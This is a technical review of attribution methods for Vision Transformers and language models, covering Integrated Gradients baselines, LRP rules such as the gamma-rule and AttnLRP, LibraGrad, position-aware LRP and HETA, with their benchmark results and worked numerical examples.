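Unlike text, images have features of two sizes, patches and pixels. In ViT-B-16, the model in most of the tests below, each of the 196 patches holds 16 × 16 pixels, or 768 colour values. IG and LRP can stop at the patch embeddings and give 196 scores, or continue through the linear layer below them and score all 50,176 pixels, while methods built on attention maps can only score patches.

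Completeness doesn't favour either size, but deletion tests can rank the same methods very differently on pixels and on patches.

### Black pixels and other baselines

Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for IG. Since IG multiplies each averaged gradient by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel always gets a score of zero with this baseline. For a photograph of a black cat in the snow, the attributions still sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the photograph and the baseline, but only the snow and the lighter parts of the cat can get nonzero scores.

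For most ImageNet models, a baseline of zero is a brownish grey, not black. These models first subtract the average colour of the training images and divide by the standard deviation, which gives black a red value of about −2.1. Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline then gives pixels of that grey, rather than black pixels, an attribution of zero. Gradient × Input and LRP do the same when they score pixels, because they multiply by $x_i$ directly.

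Barkan, Elisha and colleagues (2024), in *BEE*, compared five kinds of baseline: a constant value, a blurred copy of the input, uniform random noise, the input with Gaussian noise added, and examples from the training data. Each has its own bias. A blurred baseline, for example, gives low scores to smooth areas, which blurring hardly changes. On the convolutional network ResNet-101, they counted how often each kind produced the best heatmap for an image. Uniform noise was best for 51% of images when judged by deletion, and Gaussian noise was best for 41% when judged by insertion. The constant baseline was best for at most 16% of images on any of eight measures.

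These counts show that the best baseline depends on the test. They come from a method that integrates over the network's last convolutional layer, so they don't show how ordinary IG would rank with a better baseline. With standard settings on ResNet-101, IG came second of ten existing methods on deletion but eighth on insertion.

BEE exploits this dependence by learning which kinds of baseline do well on a chosen measure. For each image, it draws eight baselines, computes a heatmap from each and keeps the one that scores best. On a Vision Transformer it interpolates the attention matrices instead of the pixels. With ViT-B it got a deletion score of 10.94, where lower is better, against 12.89 for the best earlier method. But the competing methods produced only one heatmap per image. If the scores of eight heatmaps were independent draws from a normal distribution, the best would on average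 be 1.4 standard deviations better than the mean, even if no kind of baseline were better than another. Barkan and colleagues didn't include IG in their Vision Transformer comparison, so the best evidence on how the baseline affects IG in Transformers is still Enguehard's result on text, where using the mask token as the baseline moved IG ahead of its rival.

### Gradient shattering

A gradient describes the score only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input, and in a deep network that neighbourhood can be tiny. Two ReLUs are enough to build a function that rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1:

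$$T(x) = 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x - \tfrac12).$$

Stacking ten such layers gives a zigzag of 1,024 straight pieces. The output stays between 0 and 1, but the slope alternates between 1,024 and −1,024, and moving $x$ by a thousandth usually reverses its sign. This is an example of gradient shattering, in which the gradients at neighbouring inputs become less correlated as a network gets deeper. A heatmap made from these gradients looks like noise.

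Real Vision Transformers are much smoother than this example, partly because residual connections carry each signal past the nonlinearities unchanged, but the noise is still a practical problem. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues shifted photographs slightly and checked whether the heatmaps of Swin, a Transformer that restricts attention to local windows, shifted with them. The rank correlation was about 0.90 for their LRP method and between 0.41 and 0.61 for a gradient map.

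Achtibat and colleagues saw pronounced noise in Vision Transformers but none in language models, and suspect that this is because text is discrete. The number of values summed for each score may also contribute. A token's score in LLaMA 2-7b is a sum over 4,096 embedding dimensions, so much of the noise can cancel, while a pixel's score is a sum over only three colour channels.

Averaging gradients along a path should reduce the noise in IG, but only slowly. If the noise at different points were independent, 20 steps would reduce it by a factor of about 4.5.

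### The γ-rule

LRP can reduce the noise inside each layer instead. The ε-rule amplifies relevance whenever large positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, as in the example of Chefer and colleagues with 1,000 and −999. The γ-rule gives extra weight to the contributions that have the same sign as the neuron's output. For a positive output $z_j$ it is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij} + \gamma\, z_{ij}^{+}}{z_j + \gamma \sum_k z_{kj}^{+}}\, R_j, \qquad z_{ij}^{+} = \max(0, z_{ij}),$$

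where $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ as before. For a negative output, the rule boosts the negative contributions instead.

Suppose that a neuron receives contributions of 10 and −9, so its output is 1, and that its relevance is also 1. The inputs then receive:

| $\gamma$ | Input contributing 10 | Input contributing −9 | Sum of absolute values |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (ε-rule) | 10 | −9 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 7 | −6 | 13 |
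| 0.25 | 3.57 | −2.57 | 6.14 |
| 1 | 1.82 | −0.82 | 2.64 |
| ∞ | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The two relevances sum to 1 in every row, so both the γ-rule and the ε-rule conserve relevance. But the amounts that cancel are much smaller with the γ-rule, and this difference compounds over the layers. If three layers in a row behaved like this neuron, the sum of absolute values could grow to 6,859 with the ε-rule and to about 230 with $\gamma = 0.25$.

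However, the γ-rule makes attributions within the layer less accurate. Removing the first input lowers this neuron's output by 10, and IG, Gradient × Input and the ε-rule all assign that input 10, but the γ-rule assigns it 3.57. The γ-rule also breaks implementation invariance. If two separate neurons carried the 10 and the −9 and a residual connection added them, the function would be the same, but the γ-rule would assign the inputs 10 and −9. With a very large $\gamma$, evidence against a positive output disappears from the attribution.

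Users also have to choose $\gamma$. Achtibat and colleagues searched over several rules for four types of layer. They chose $\gamma = 0.25$ for the layer that embeds the patches, $\gamma = 0.05$ for the linear layers outside attention, and the ε-rule for the projections inside attention. The same settings were also best on two larger models, but Achtibat and colleagues warn that other models may need different ones. They chose the settings using the same deletion score they report as their result, so some of the improvement may come from tuning to that score. In *HiLRP*, Nishankar and colleagues avoid most of the tuning by using $\gamma = 0.25$ for nearly all of their ten architectures, with a lower value only for the convolutional layers of one model family.

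### Results on ImageNet

Achtibat and colleagues tested the methods on 3,200 ImageNet photographs. They used the same two-order deletion test as for the language models, but zeroed individual pixels instead of tokens.

| Method | ViT-B-16 | ViT-L-16 | ViT-L-32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| IG, 20 steps | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| GAE (gradient-weighted attention rollout) | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
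| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| CP-LRP, ε-rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| CP-LRP, γ-rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
| AttnLRP, ε-rule | 2.79 | – | – |
| AttnLRP, γ-rule | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

KernelSHAP uses 2,000 altered copies of each image to estimate Shapley values for about 100 regions. It did much better than IG, but Achtibat and colleagues gave it a baseline that they had found worked better than zero, while they ran IG with default settings, as in the language tests.

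The four LRP results for ViT-B-16 show the effect of each design choice separately. Changing the linear-layer rule from ε to γ added 3.53 to CP-LRP and 3.40 to AttnLRP. Passing relevance through the softmax instead of freezing the attention weights added 0.26 with the ε-rule and 0.13 with the γ-rule. The change of linear-layer rule therefore had at least 13 times the effect of the change in how attention was treated. The larger models show the same pattern, and on ViT-L-32 the softmax treatment added only 0.07, with a standard error of 0.04 for each method. Because the difference is so small, Achtibat and colleagues recommend not propagating relevance through the softmax in Vision Transformers when efficiency matters. Comparing the tuned AttnLRP with the original CP-LRP (6.19 against 2.53) would overstate the effect of the attention rules, since the improvement came almost entirely from the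 γ-rule.

With CP-LRP on ViT-B-16, switching from the ε-rule to the γ-rule lowered the average logit from 2.45 to 1.53 when the most relevant pixels were deleted first, and raised it from 4.98 to 7.59 when the least relevant were deleted first. About three quarters of the gain came from the lowest-ranked pixels, which have the most negative scores. Under the ε-rule, many of these were probably important pixels whose scores had the wrong sign because of noise. IG seems to have the same problem. When its lowest-ranked pixels were deleted first, the average logit was 4.10, worse than the 4.71 for a random order.

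### LibraGrad

Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, repair the gradient itself, so that any gradient-based method can use it. They start from a form of completeness that counts the biases:

$$f(x) = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x + \sum_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i.$$

The paper proves that every network of linear layers and ReLUs satisfies this equation, except where a ReLU's input is zero, and that stacking such layers or adding residual connections preserves the property. The paper uses this result to explain why gradient methods worked well on older convolutional networks. Products and divisions break the equation for the same reasons that they break conservation under Gradient × Input.

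LibraGrad restores it by changing the backward pass in two ways. It prunes a path by treating one factor as a constant, or it keeps both paths and halves their gradients. Most of the resulting rules are familiar from LRP:

| Operation | LibraGrad's backward pass | Corresponding LRP rule |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | Attention weights constant | CP-LRP |
| LayerNorm | Standard deviation constant | CP-LRP and AttnLRP |
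| GELU, SiLU | $x$ times a constant gate | Relevance passes unchanged |
| Product of two feed-forward branches | Each gradient halved | AttnLRP |

Gradient × Input with these changes is therefore the same as LRP with the ε-rule. The combination with other gradient methods is new. FullGrad, for example, adds the contributions of all the biases to the heatmap, at the positions where they enter the network. With LibraGrad, FullGrad's scores summed to the logit without measurable error on all seven large models tested, compared with an average error of 11.0 without it.

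For comparison, the average error was 6.2 for IG with 50 steps, 13.6 for AttnLRP and 216.1 for CP-LRP. The LRP figures look worse than they are because LRP leaves the biases' share out of the heatmap, while FullGrad includes it. The IG error is a real integration error, and Mehri and colleagues trace it to the normalisation problem seen earlier with a zero baseline. Their proof that this error is unavoidable for a fixed number of steps lets $\epsilon$ shrink to zero, but a real model's $\epsilon$ is fixed. A zero image also doesn't produce a zero input to the first LayerNorm, since the embedding layer's bias and the position vectors remain.

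The faithfulness test measures how often the model still predicts its original class as patches are removed in order of decreasing relevance. The table gives 100 minus the average percentage, so higher is better. The mean covers all seven models, except for GAE, whose mean leaves out SigLIP-L because GAE can't run on it.

| Method | ViT-L | EVA2-S | SigLIP-L | DeiT3-H | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
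| Random | 29.5 | 21.2 | 32.8 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Gradient × Input | 33.9 | 32.3 | 40.8 | 35.1 | 30.7 |
| IG, 50 steps | 35.9 | 34.8 | 44.0 | 33.2 | 32.1 |
| CP-LRP | 33.2 | 48.0 | 55.4 | 56.3 | 39.8 |
| AttnLRP | 41.8 | 63.5 | 62.2 | 40.7 | 44.9 |
| Gradient × Input with LibraGrad | 40.5 | 64.1 | 51.1 | 47.7 | 45.1 |
| GAE | 51.8 | 40.7 | – | 64.6 | 48.7 |
| FullGrad+ | 45.1 | 48.0 | 43.6 | 41.9 | 40.6 |
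| FullGrad+ with LibraGrad | 62.4 | 71.7 | 73.5 | 71.5 | 64.2 |

AttnLRP beat IG on six of the seven models. On the seventh, FlexiViT-L, both were close to random. LibraGrad raised the mean score of every gradient method. Mehri and colleagues describe the improvement as universal, but on medical X-rays, for example, LibraGrad lowered the score of Gradient × Input on ViT-B from 25.5 to 21.6.

The best method, FullGrad+ with LibraGrad, isn't complete. It adds up the Gradient × Input maps of every layer, and each map already sums to the output, apart from the biases' contribution. In a network with 12 layers and no biases, its scores would sum to 12 times the logit. Its advantage over the plain corrected gradient (64.2 against 45.1) therefore can't come from completeness. Combining layers may help by averaging out noise, or because hidden states in later layers are closer to the decision.

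An ablation on EVA2-S is consistent with what Ali and colleagues found on text. Removing the LayerNorm correction lowered FullGrad+'s score from 71.7 to 49.9. Removing the attention correction lowered it only to 65.2, and removing the GELU and SiLU correction hardly changed it.

### Deleting pixels or patches

The two sets of experiments disagree about GAE. On ViT-B it did far worse than AttnLRP in one and far better in the other. The γ-rule may explain part of this, since AttnLRP's small lead over IG in the LibraGrad tests looks more like the ε-rule results. But it can't explain why GAE and IG also changed places. The table compares only the tests that delete the most relevant features first, on ImageNet:

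| Method | Pixels set to zero: average logit (lower is better) | Patches removed: LibraGrad's measure (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.71 | 26.5 |
| IG | 2.55 | 35.4 |
| GAE | 4.01 | 58.2 |

A pixel-level method can identify the scattered pixels that most damage the prediction when set to zero. GAE can't do this because it scores whole patches. The pixel-level method loses this advantage when the test removes whole patches, and IG then has to sum 768 noisy values to rank each patch.

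This explanation is not certain because the tests also differ in other ways. Mehri and colleagues measured accuracy instead of logits, and they removed patches from the input entirely while keeping the positions of the others. They point out that blackened patches create the usual mismatch with the training data, that blackening does nothing to a black drawing, and that the model can still use a blackened patch for its internal calculations. Removing patches is the more relevant test for a reader who wants to know which region of a photograph mattered.

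### Comparisons from 2026

*Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) compares 13 methods, including IG and AttnLRP, on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. One test was whether the highest-scoring pixel lay inside a box around the object. On ViT-B/16, it did in 83% of cases for AttnLRP and 64% for IG, but the rate for a random pixel is 61% because the boxes are large. AttnLRP's heatmaps also changed somewhat less when the researchers altered the image slightly (0.926 against 1.110, where lower is better). IG did better on two other image models, with 92% on the convolutional network ResNet-50 and 90% on EfficientViT-B2, which replaces softmax attention with a linear form.

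SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, is good at finding the object but does poorly on faithfulness. In the 2026 benchmark, it found the object in 85% of cases, more often than AttnLRP, but it scored −0.04 in Achtibat and colleagues' deletion test on the same architecture. The likely reason is that the benchmark takes the absolute value of every score. SmoothGrad doesn't multiply by the input, so its sign only indicates whether brightening a pixel would raise the class score. Taking absolute values discards this sign, but a deletion test that ranks signed scores depends on it.

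LRP isn't always the best method for scoring image patches. *What Helps---and What Hurts* proposes BiCAM, which scored 0.382 in the paper's ImageNet deletion test, better than LRP's 0.340.

Many newer vision models restrict attention to windows, merge patches between stages or mix in convolutions. IG runs on all of them unchanged, but the 2026 benchmark reports AttnLRP only for ViT-B/16, because its software has no rules for the other kinds of attention. *HiLRP* supplies such rules and uses the γ-rule with frozen attention weights throughout. Nishankar and colleagues chose to freeze the weights because AttnLRP's softmax rule more than doubled the conservation error on ViT-B, although it located objects better.

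## Tests of relevance propagation published in 2025

The main evidence for AttnLRP in 2024 came from deletion tests that its developers ran. In 2025, other researchers published one study that compared its scores with the effect of removing single words and another that extended it to assign relevance to word positions. A third study, which shares some authors with *AttnLRP*, used sentences in which grammar determines which word should matter.

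### The same product, factored in two ways

You and colleagues, who presented their study at the BlackboxNLP workshop in November 2025, start with the function $y = x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(2, 3, 4)$, where the output is 24. AttnLRP's product rule gives half of the relevance to each of two factors, so the result depends on the order of multiplication:

- For $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$, the rule gives 12 to $x_3$ and 12 to the intermediate product, which passes 6 to $x_1$ and 6 to $x_2$.
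- For $x_1(x_2x_3)$, it gives 12 to $x_1$, and $x_2$ and $x_3$ get 6 each.

Both networks compute the same function, but $x_1$ and $x_3$ swap scores. One such pair of networks proves that the rule violates implementation invariance.

| Method | $(x_1x_2)\,x_3$ | $x_1(x_2x_3)$ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | (6, 6, 12) | (12, 6, 6) | 24 |
| IG, zero baseline | (8, 8, 8) | (8, 8, 8) | 24 |
| Leave-one-out | (24, 24, 24) | (24, 24, 24) | 72 |

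Sundararajan and colleagues made the general objection to LRP in 2017, using two ReLU networks. Keeping the bias in the ε-rule's denominator removes the difference in the 2017 example, but the new example has no bias.

AttnLRP has a remedy for this function. Its rule for a product of $N$ factors assigns each factor $1/N$ of the relevance, so if a network multiplies all three numbers in one step, their attributions are (8, 8, 8), the same as with IG.

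Standard attention must multiply in one order because the softmax comes between the two products. Linear attention omits the softmax, so a program can compute either $(QK^\top)V$ or $Q(K^\top V)$. You et al. trained a one-layer linear-attention network on MNIST digits shrunk to 14 × 14 pixels, with one token per pixel, and it reached 85% accuracy. They compared heatmaps from the two multiplication orders, using the same weights for both. The heatmaps agreed perfectly for IG and leave-one-out, but their average correlation for AttnLRP was only 0.79.

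The size of the disagreement is easy to understand with the proof by Arras and colleagues that AttnLRP amounts to Gradient × Input with the gradient halved at every product. Let $g_Q$, $g_K$ and $g_V$ be a pixel's ordinary Gradient × Input scores through its query, key and value. The two orders then give it

$$\tfrac14 g_Q + \tfrac14 g_K + \tfrac12 g_V \qquad\text{and}\qquad \tfrac12 g_Q + \tfrac14 g_K + \tfrac14 g_V.$$

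The order of multiplication therefore determines whether the pixel's role as a value or its role as a query counts double. CP-LRP would also have trouble, because it holds the attention weights constant and the second order of multiplication never computes them.

IG predicted leave-one-out scores poorly in this experiment, despite its invariance. Its correlation with them was −0.37, compared with 0.07 and −0.07 for the two versions of AttnLRP.

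### Whether scores should depend on the computation

Sundararajan and colleagues defend the axiom of implementation invariance by arguing that attribution means assigning credit for the output to the inputs, regardless of how the network is built. Training may also reach different weights for the same function depending on the random initialization, and they consider it undesirable for attributions to differ for that reason. Gradients satisfy the axiom because the chain rule gives the same result however the network is divided into steps. The ratios that LRP uses in place of derivatives don't generally obey the chain rule.

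A defender of LRP can reply that its scores may reasonably depend on the network's computation, because they are meant to explain it. Achtibat and colleagues describe LRP as treating the network as a graph and following the flow of activations backwards through it. The reply seems right for internal neurons. The neuron that holds $x_1x_2$ exists in only one of the two networks above, and someone who wants to switch it off needs scores for that network.

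The reply is less convincing for input scores. Reordering the multiplications in linear attention to save time changes the heatmap without changing anything the model has learned. A reader who takes the heatmap as evidence of how the model responds to its input would be misled.

*Optimizing Explanations by Network Canonization and Hyperparameter Search* (Pahde, 2023) discusses the usual practical answer, canonization, which means rewriting a network in a standard form before applying the rules, for example by merging a batch normalisation layer into the convolution before it. You et al. suggest doing the same for whole attention blocks, but they haven't built such a method or shown a violation in a standard softmax Transformer, where the order of the two products is fixed. Other parts of a Transformer also multiply signals, so the problem may still arise there, but no one has measured its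 effect.

### Leave-one-out scores on BERT

You and colleagues measured leave-one-out scores on BERT-base classifiers for SST-2 and IMDB by blocking attention to one token at a time and recording the drop in the predicted class's logit. They correlated these drops with the attributions for each text and averaged the correlations over the dataset. They also ran the two-order deletion test, removing single tokens on SST-2 and blocks of 16 tokens on IMDB.

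| Method | SST-2: correlation | SST-2: deletion | IMDB: correlation | IMDB: deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | 1.00 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 3.14 |
| IG | −0.05 | 0.12 | 0.00 | −0.72 |
| Attention rollout | 0.08 | 0.35 | 0.04 | 1.47 |
| AttnLRP | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.25 | 6.36 |
| CP-LRP | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.26 | 6.75 |

CP-LRP, which does not propagate relevance through the softmax, agreed with leave-one-out much more closely than AttnLRP did on SST-2, but the two were nearly tied on IMDB. The paper doesn't give the baseline or number of steps used for Integrated Gradients, so that method's poor results are hard to interpret.

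To find out where the softmax matters, the researchers switched from AttnLRP's attention rules to CP-LRP's in some of BERT's 12 layers. On SST-2, switching the first six layers raised the correlation only from 0.22 to 0.29, while switching the last six raised it to 0.55, slightly more than switching all twelve. The best single layer to switch was the tenth, which gave 0.32. On IMDB, by contrast, switching the first seven to nine layers gave the best correlation, 0.30, and switching only the last two lowered it to 0.20. The conclusion that skipping the softmax helps most in middle and late layers therefore rests mainly on the SST-2 results.

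You et al. suspect that the linear approximation of the softmax in AttnLRP's rule is a source of error, in addition to the softmax's default weight. Suppose two positions both have a score of 10, with values of 4 and 0, so that the output is 2. Setting the first score to zero reduces the output by almost 2. AttnLRP gives the first attention weight a relevance of 1, and the softmax rule turns this into $10 \times (1 - 0.5) = 5$ for the score. This is more than twice the actual drop because the linear approximation is applied far outside the range in which it is accurate.

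However, the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of how each method treats the softmax. CP-LRP also sends all of a head's relevance to the values, whereas AttnLRP sends half, so AttnLRP gives the value path less weight relative to the residual connection. Either difference could have caused the gap on SST-2.

The scaling of the heatmaps may also have distorted the correlations. You et al. normalised every map to sum to 1 before computing them. If they divided by the signed total, they reversed every sign in any map with a negative total, and so reversed the sign of its correlation. This would affect AttnLRP more than CP-LRP, because AttnLRP's input scores can have a negative total even when the output is positive, as in the earlier example with a sum of −1.47.

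### Relevance for positions

Attention alone treats a text as an unordered set of tokens, so every Transformer needs some encoding of position. *Revisiting LRP*, which Yarden Bakish and colleagues presented at NeurIPS 2025, argues that earlier LRP methods lose the relevance belonging to this encoding.

In models such as BERT and the image model DeiT, the first block receives the sum $z_i = E_i + P_i$ of a content embedding and a position vector. A heatmap that shows only the content embedding's relevance omits the position vector's share, which Bakish and colleagues measured as 16.75% of the relevance in DeiT-Tiny, 22.39% in DeiT-Small and 9.22% in DeiT-Base.

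Their method, PA-LRP, pairs each token with a separate position feature for every layer that uses position. The rule for passing relevance to these features depends on the type of encoding:

| Encoding | How it enters the model | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| Learned | A trained vector added to the embedding | ε-rule for the sum |
| Sinusoidal | Fixed sine and cosine values added to the embedding | The same, with the values read from a table |
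| Rotary (RoPE) | A rotation of queries and keys in every layer | Half of the rotated vector's relevance goes to the rotation |
| ALiBi | A term proportional to distance, added to the attention score | ε-rule for the sum, then again for the two positions |

For a learned encoding, the rule is

$$R(P_i) = \frac{P_i}{P_i + E_i + \varepsilon}\,R(z_i),$$

applied to each entry of the vector. If the content contributes 3 and the position 1, a relevance of 8 splits into 6 and 2.

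The rotary rule is harder to justify. At position zero, the rotation changes nothing, but the rule still gives it half of the relevance. This implicitly compares the rotation with a matrix of zeros, although comparing it with no rotation would be more natural. The proof that the rule conserves relevance also assumes that the underlying LRP method conserves it, but AttnLRP's softmax rule does not.

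The ALiBi rule has a more serious problem. If token 100 attends to token 99 and the distance term has a relevance of 1, the formulas as printed give 100 to the first position and 99 to the second, for a total of 199 instead of 1. A minus sign on the second score would correct the total. But if the same two tokens appeared 1,000 places later, the scores would be 1,100 and −1,099, even though ALiBi depends only on the distance between them.

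Bakish and colleagues also construct a small attention layer whose output depends only on position, and show that existing rules give every token a score of zero. Their example leaves out the softmax. With a softmax, the attention weights would add up to one, and because both values are the same constant, position would have no effect on the output. A score of zero for the words is also defensible in their example, because changing the words wouldn't change the output.

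The experiments are stronger evidence than these examples. The researchers tested language models with rotary encodings by adding tokens in order of relevance and measuring the model's confidence (higher is better) and a squared error (lower is better).

| Model and task | Confidence: AttnLRP | Confidence: positions only | Confidence: PA-LRP | Error: AttnLRP | Error: positions only | Error: PA-LRP |
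|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2-7b, IMDB | 0.779 | 0.771 | 0.796 | 7.63 | 6.79 | 6.52 |
| Tiny-LLaMA, IMDB | 0.803 | 0.788 | 0.806 | 8.07 | 3.92 | 4.92 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, multiple choice | 0.365 | 0.374 | 0.377 | 66.4 | 61.0 | 61.3 |
| LLaMA 3-8B, next word | 0.559 | 0.557 | 0.562 | 41.7 | 40.5 | 40.5 |

The gains in confidence are small, but some reductions in error are substantial. The paper reports a 51.41% reduction for Tiny-LLaMA, but that figure is for the version that uses only positions. The reduction for PA-LRP itself is 39%. In the corresponding removal test on Tiny-LLaMA, AttnLRP had a slightly lower error than PA-LRP (4.03 against 4.08).

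On DeiT, PA-LRP did better than AttnLRP in all six comparisons that removed the least relevant patches first, by an average of 4.0 points for the predicted class. When the most relevant patches were removed first, AttnLRP did better in three of the six comparisons, including both on DeiT-Tiny. PA-LRP's heatmaps also matched hand-drawn outlines of objects somewhat better. On DeiT-Tiny, for example, the overlap was 55.9%, compared with 52.9% for AttnLRP. PA-LRP's heatmaps tend to cover whole objects, which raises the overlap whether or not the model used the whole object.

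It isn't clear how much of PA-LRP's improvement over AttnLRP comes from accounting for position. PA-LRP also adds up only positive contributions, separately for each layer. Without the separate sums, its confidence score on LLaMA 2-7b fell from 0.796 to 0.759, below AttnLRP's 0.779. Running AttnLRP with the same positive-only sums would have separated their effect from that of position. The tests also mask tokens and patches but never change position alone, so moving words while keeping their content would test the effect of position more directly.

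### Subject and verb as a known answer

Arras and colleagues used subject-verb agreement as a test because grammar determines which word should be most relevant. For example, in "the keys to the old cabinet are", the verb is plural because "keys" is plural. They explained the difference between the logits of the singular and plural verb forms and checked whether the subject received the highest relevance.

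The roughly 28,500 sentences come from Wikipedia. Each has between one and four nouns of the opposite number between subject and verb, like "cabinet" in the example, so a method can't succeed just by highlighting nearby nouns. A syntactic parser identified the subjects. BERT received the whole sentence with the verb masked, whereas GPT-2 and Llama 3 received only the part before the verb. The evaluation used only correct predictions, which the models made on 92% to 97% of the sentences.

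The study includes ALTI-Logit, a method that splits the final logit into each layer's contributions through the residual connections. It traces the attention contributions back to the input tokens, holding the attention weights and normalisation factors constant, but doesn't trace the feed-forward contributions any further. An earlier evaluation of ALTI-Logit had marked the first subject in each sentence as correct, even if it belonged to a different verb. With the right subjects, its mean reciprocal rank on GPT-2 small rose from about 0.60 to 0.81, where 1 means the correct subject always ranks first.

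The table shows how often the subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens:

| Method | BERT base | BERT large | GPT-2 small | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.38 |
| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| ALTI-Logit | – | – | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
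| LRP, frozen attention weights | 0.69 | 0.56 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

"Gradient" here means the size of the gradient, not multiplied by the input. This method tied with AttnLRP on BERT base but was hardly better than random on Llama.

No method performed best on all three model families, and Arras and colleagues say they can't yet explain why. Gated feed-forward layers may account for part of the difference. Llama has these layers, and AttnLRP's rule for them produced about half of its advantage over CP-LRP on LLaMA 2-7b. But gates can't explain why AttnLRP beat the frozen version on BERT and lost to it on GPT-2, since neither model has them.

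The comparison between methods also depends on the measure. On GPT-2, LRP with frozen weights put a larger share of its positive relevance on the subject than ALTI-Logit did, but ALTI-Logit ranked the subject higher more often. A fourth measure was based on the expectation that relevance would be positive on the subject and zero or negative elsewhere. Random scores got 0.50 on it, and ALTI-Logit and both LRP variants did worse, so this expectation was evidently wrong.

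The subject-verb agreement test avoids unnatural inputs because it doesn't delete any of the text. But it assumes that a correct prediction relies on the subject. In "the keys that open the cabinet are", the verb "open" also shows that the subject is plural. A method that highlighted "open" would score lower, even though it might be describing the model accurately.

### Why the tests disagree about the softmax

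Propagating relevance through the softmax did better in the 2024 deletion tests on LLaMA 2-7b, but skipping it did better in the leave-one-out comparison on SST-2. Both results can be correct because the tests measure different things. A deletion test removes many tokens in sequence and uses only their ranking. Leave-one-out removes one token from an otherwise intact text, and the correlation also depends on the sizes of the scores.

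The difference is largest when words are redundant. Suppose a review gets a logit of 1 if it contains "superb" or "brilliant" or both, and "nice" adds another 0.1. In a review with all three words, the leave-one-out scores are 0, 0 and 0.1, because removing one strong word leaves the other. IG with a zero baseline, applied to the smooth version $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$, gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The two sets of scores have a correlation of −1, yet IG's ranking gives the better deletion result. When words are removed from highest score to lowest, the logit after each removal averages 0.40 in IG's order and 0.67 in the leave-one-out order.

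The BERT results show the same conflict. On IMDB, the leave-one-out ranking scored 3.14 in the deletion test, less than half the score of either LRP variant. However, the test removed tokens in blocks of 16, which put single-token scores at a disadvantage. Skipping the softmax in the last two layers lowered the correlation with leave-one-out from 0.25 to 0.20 but raised the deletion score from 6.36 to 6.67.

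Leave-one-out measures how removing a single word changes the output, and it alters the text very little. It can't detect a method's errors about the joint effects of several words. Deletion tests capture some of these effects, but they can't check the sizes of the scores, and most of their measurements come from badly damaged texts.

The choice of measure doesn't explain the whole dispute, because deletion tests also give conflicting results. On BERT, AttnLRP did slightly better than CP-LRP on SST-2 (0.83 against 0.79) but worse on IMDB (6.36 against 6.75). The SST-2 difference is probably too small to mean anything. When You and colleagues skipped the softmax in every layer except the first, the deletion score was 0.98, so changing one layer moved the score by more than the gap between the two methods. This mixture also matched leave-one-out as well as CP-LRP did, with a correlation of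 0.52. This suggests that neither rule is best for all layers, but the evidence comes from a single model on one dataset, without error ranges.

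## Second-order attribution beyond small classifiers

Attribution tests give the most conflicting results when words depend on one another, and one score per word can't show such dependence. IH can, but Janizek and colleagues tested it on DistilBERT and the later test used RoBERTa, both small models. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) applies second derivatives to language models with up to 70 billion parameters, but reports neither pair scores nor a complete attribution. For large models, methods that provide pair scores with a fixed sum exist only for models that compare two inputs.

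### How HETA scores a token

HETA explains one predicted token at a time. The quantity to explain is the log-probability of the token at position $T$, given all the tokens before it. Each earlier token $i$ gets the score

$$\mathrm{Attr}_i = M_i\,(\beta S_i + \gamma I_i),$$

where $\beta$ and $\gamma$ are both 0.5 in the main experiments.

The gate $M_i$ measures how much token $i$ feeds into the target position $T$ through attention. To compute it, HETA starts from attention rollout, keeps only the routes that end at $T$, and multiplies each route by the size of the value vector that the token sends along it. It then sums over heads and layers and rescales the gates to sum to 1 across tokens.

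The curvature $S_i$ comes from $H_{ii}$, the block of the Hessian that contains the second derivatives with respect to token $i$'s own embedding. This block is too large to compute entry by entry for every token. HETA instead draws $m$ random vectors $r_k$ of +1s and −1s, computes a Hessian-vector product for each, and averages the sums of the absolute values:

$$S_i \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \lVert H_{ii}\, r_k \rVert_1.$$

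For the last part, HETA masks token $i$ and measures how far the predicted distribution over the vocabulary moves from $P$ to $P^{(i)}$:

$$I_i = \sum_v P(v)\,\ln\frac{P(v)}{P^{(i)}(v)}.$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. It works like a leave-one-out score for the whole distribution instead of a single logit.

Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so in a standard decoder every earlier token has a causal path to the target. The gate therefore changes the tokens' weights without excluding any, although Pramanik and colleagues describe it as restricting attribution to tokens with such a path.

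### What the formula gives up

All three parts are non-negative, so HETA can't mark evidence against a prediction. Suppose a model gives the target word a probability of 0.5 and one alternative the other 0.5. Masking one token raises the target's probability to 0.9, and masking another lowers it to 0.1. The KL divergence is 0.51 in both cases, so the two tokens get the same value of $I_i$, even though the first worked against the prediction and the second supported it.

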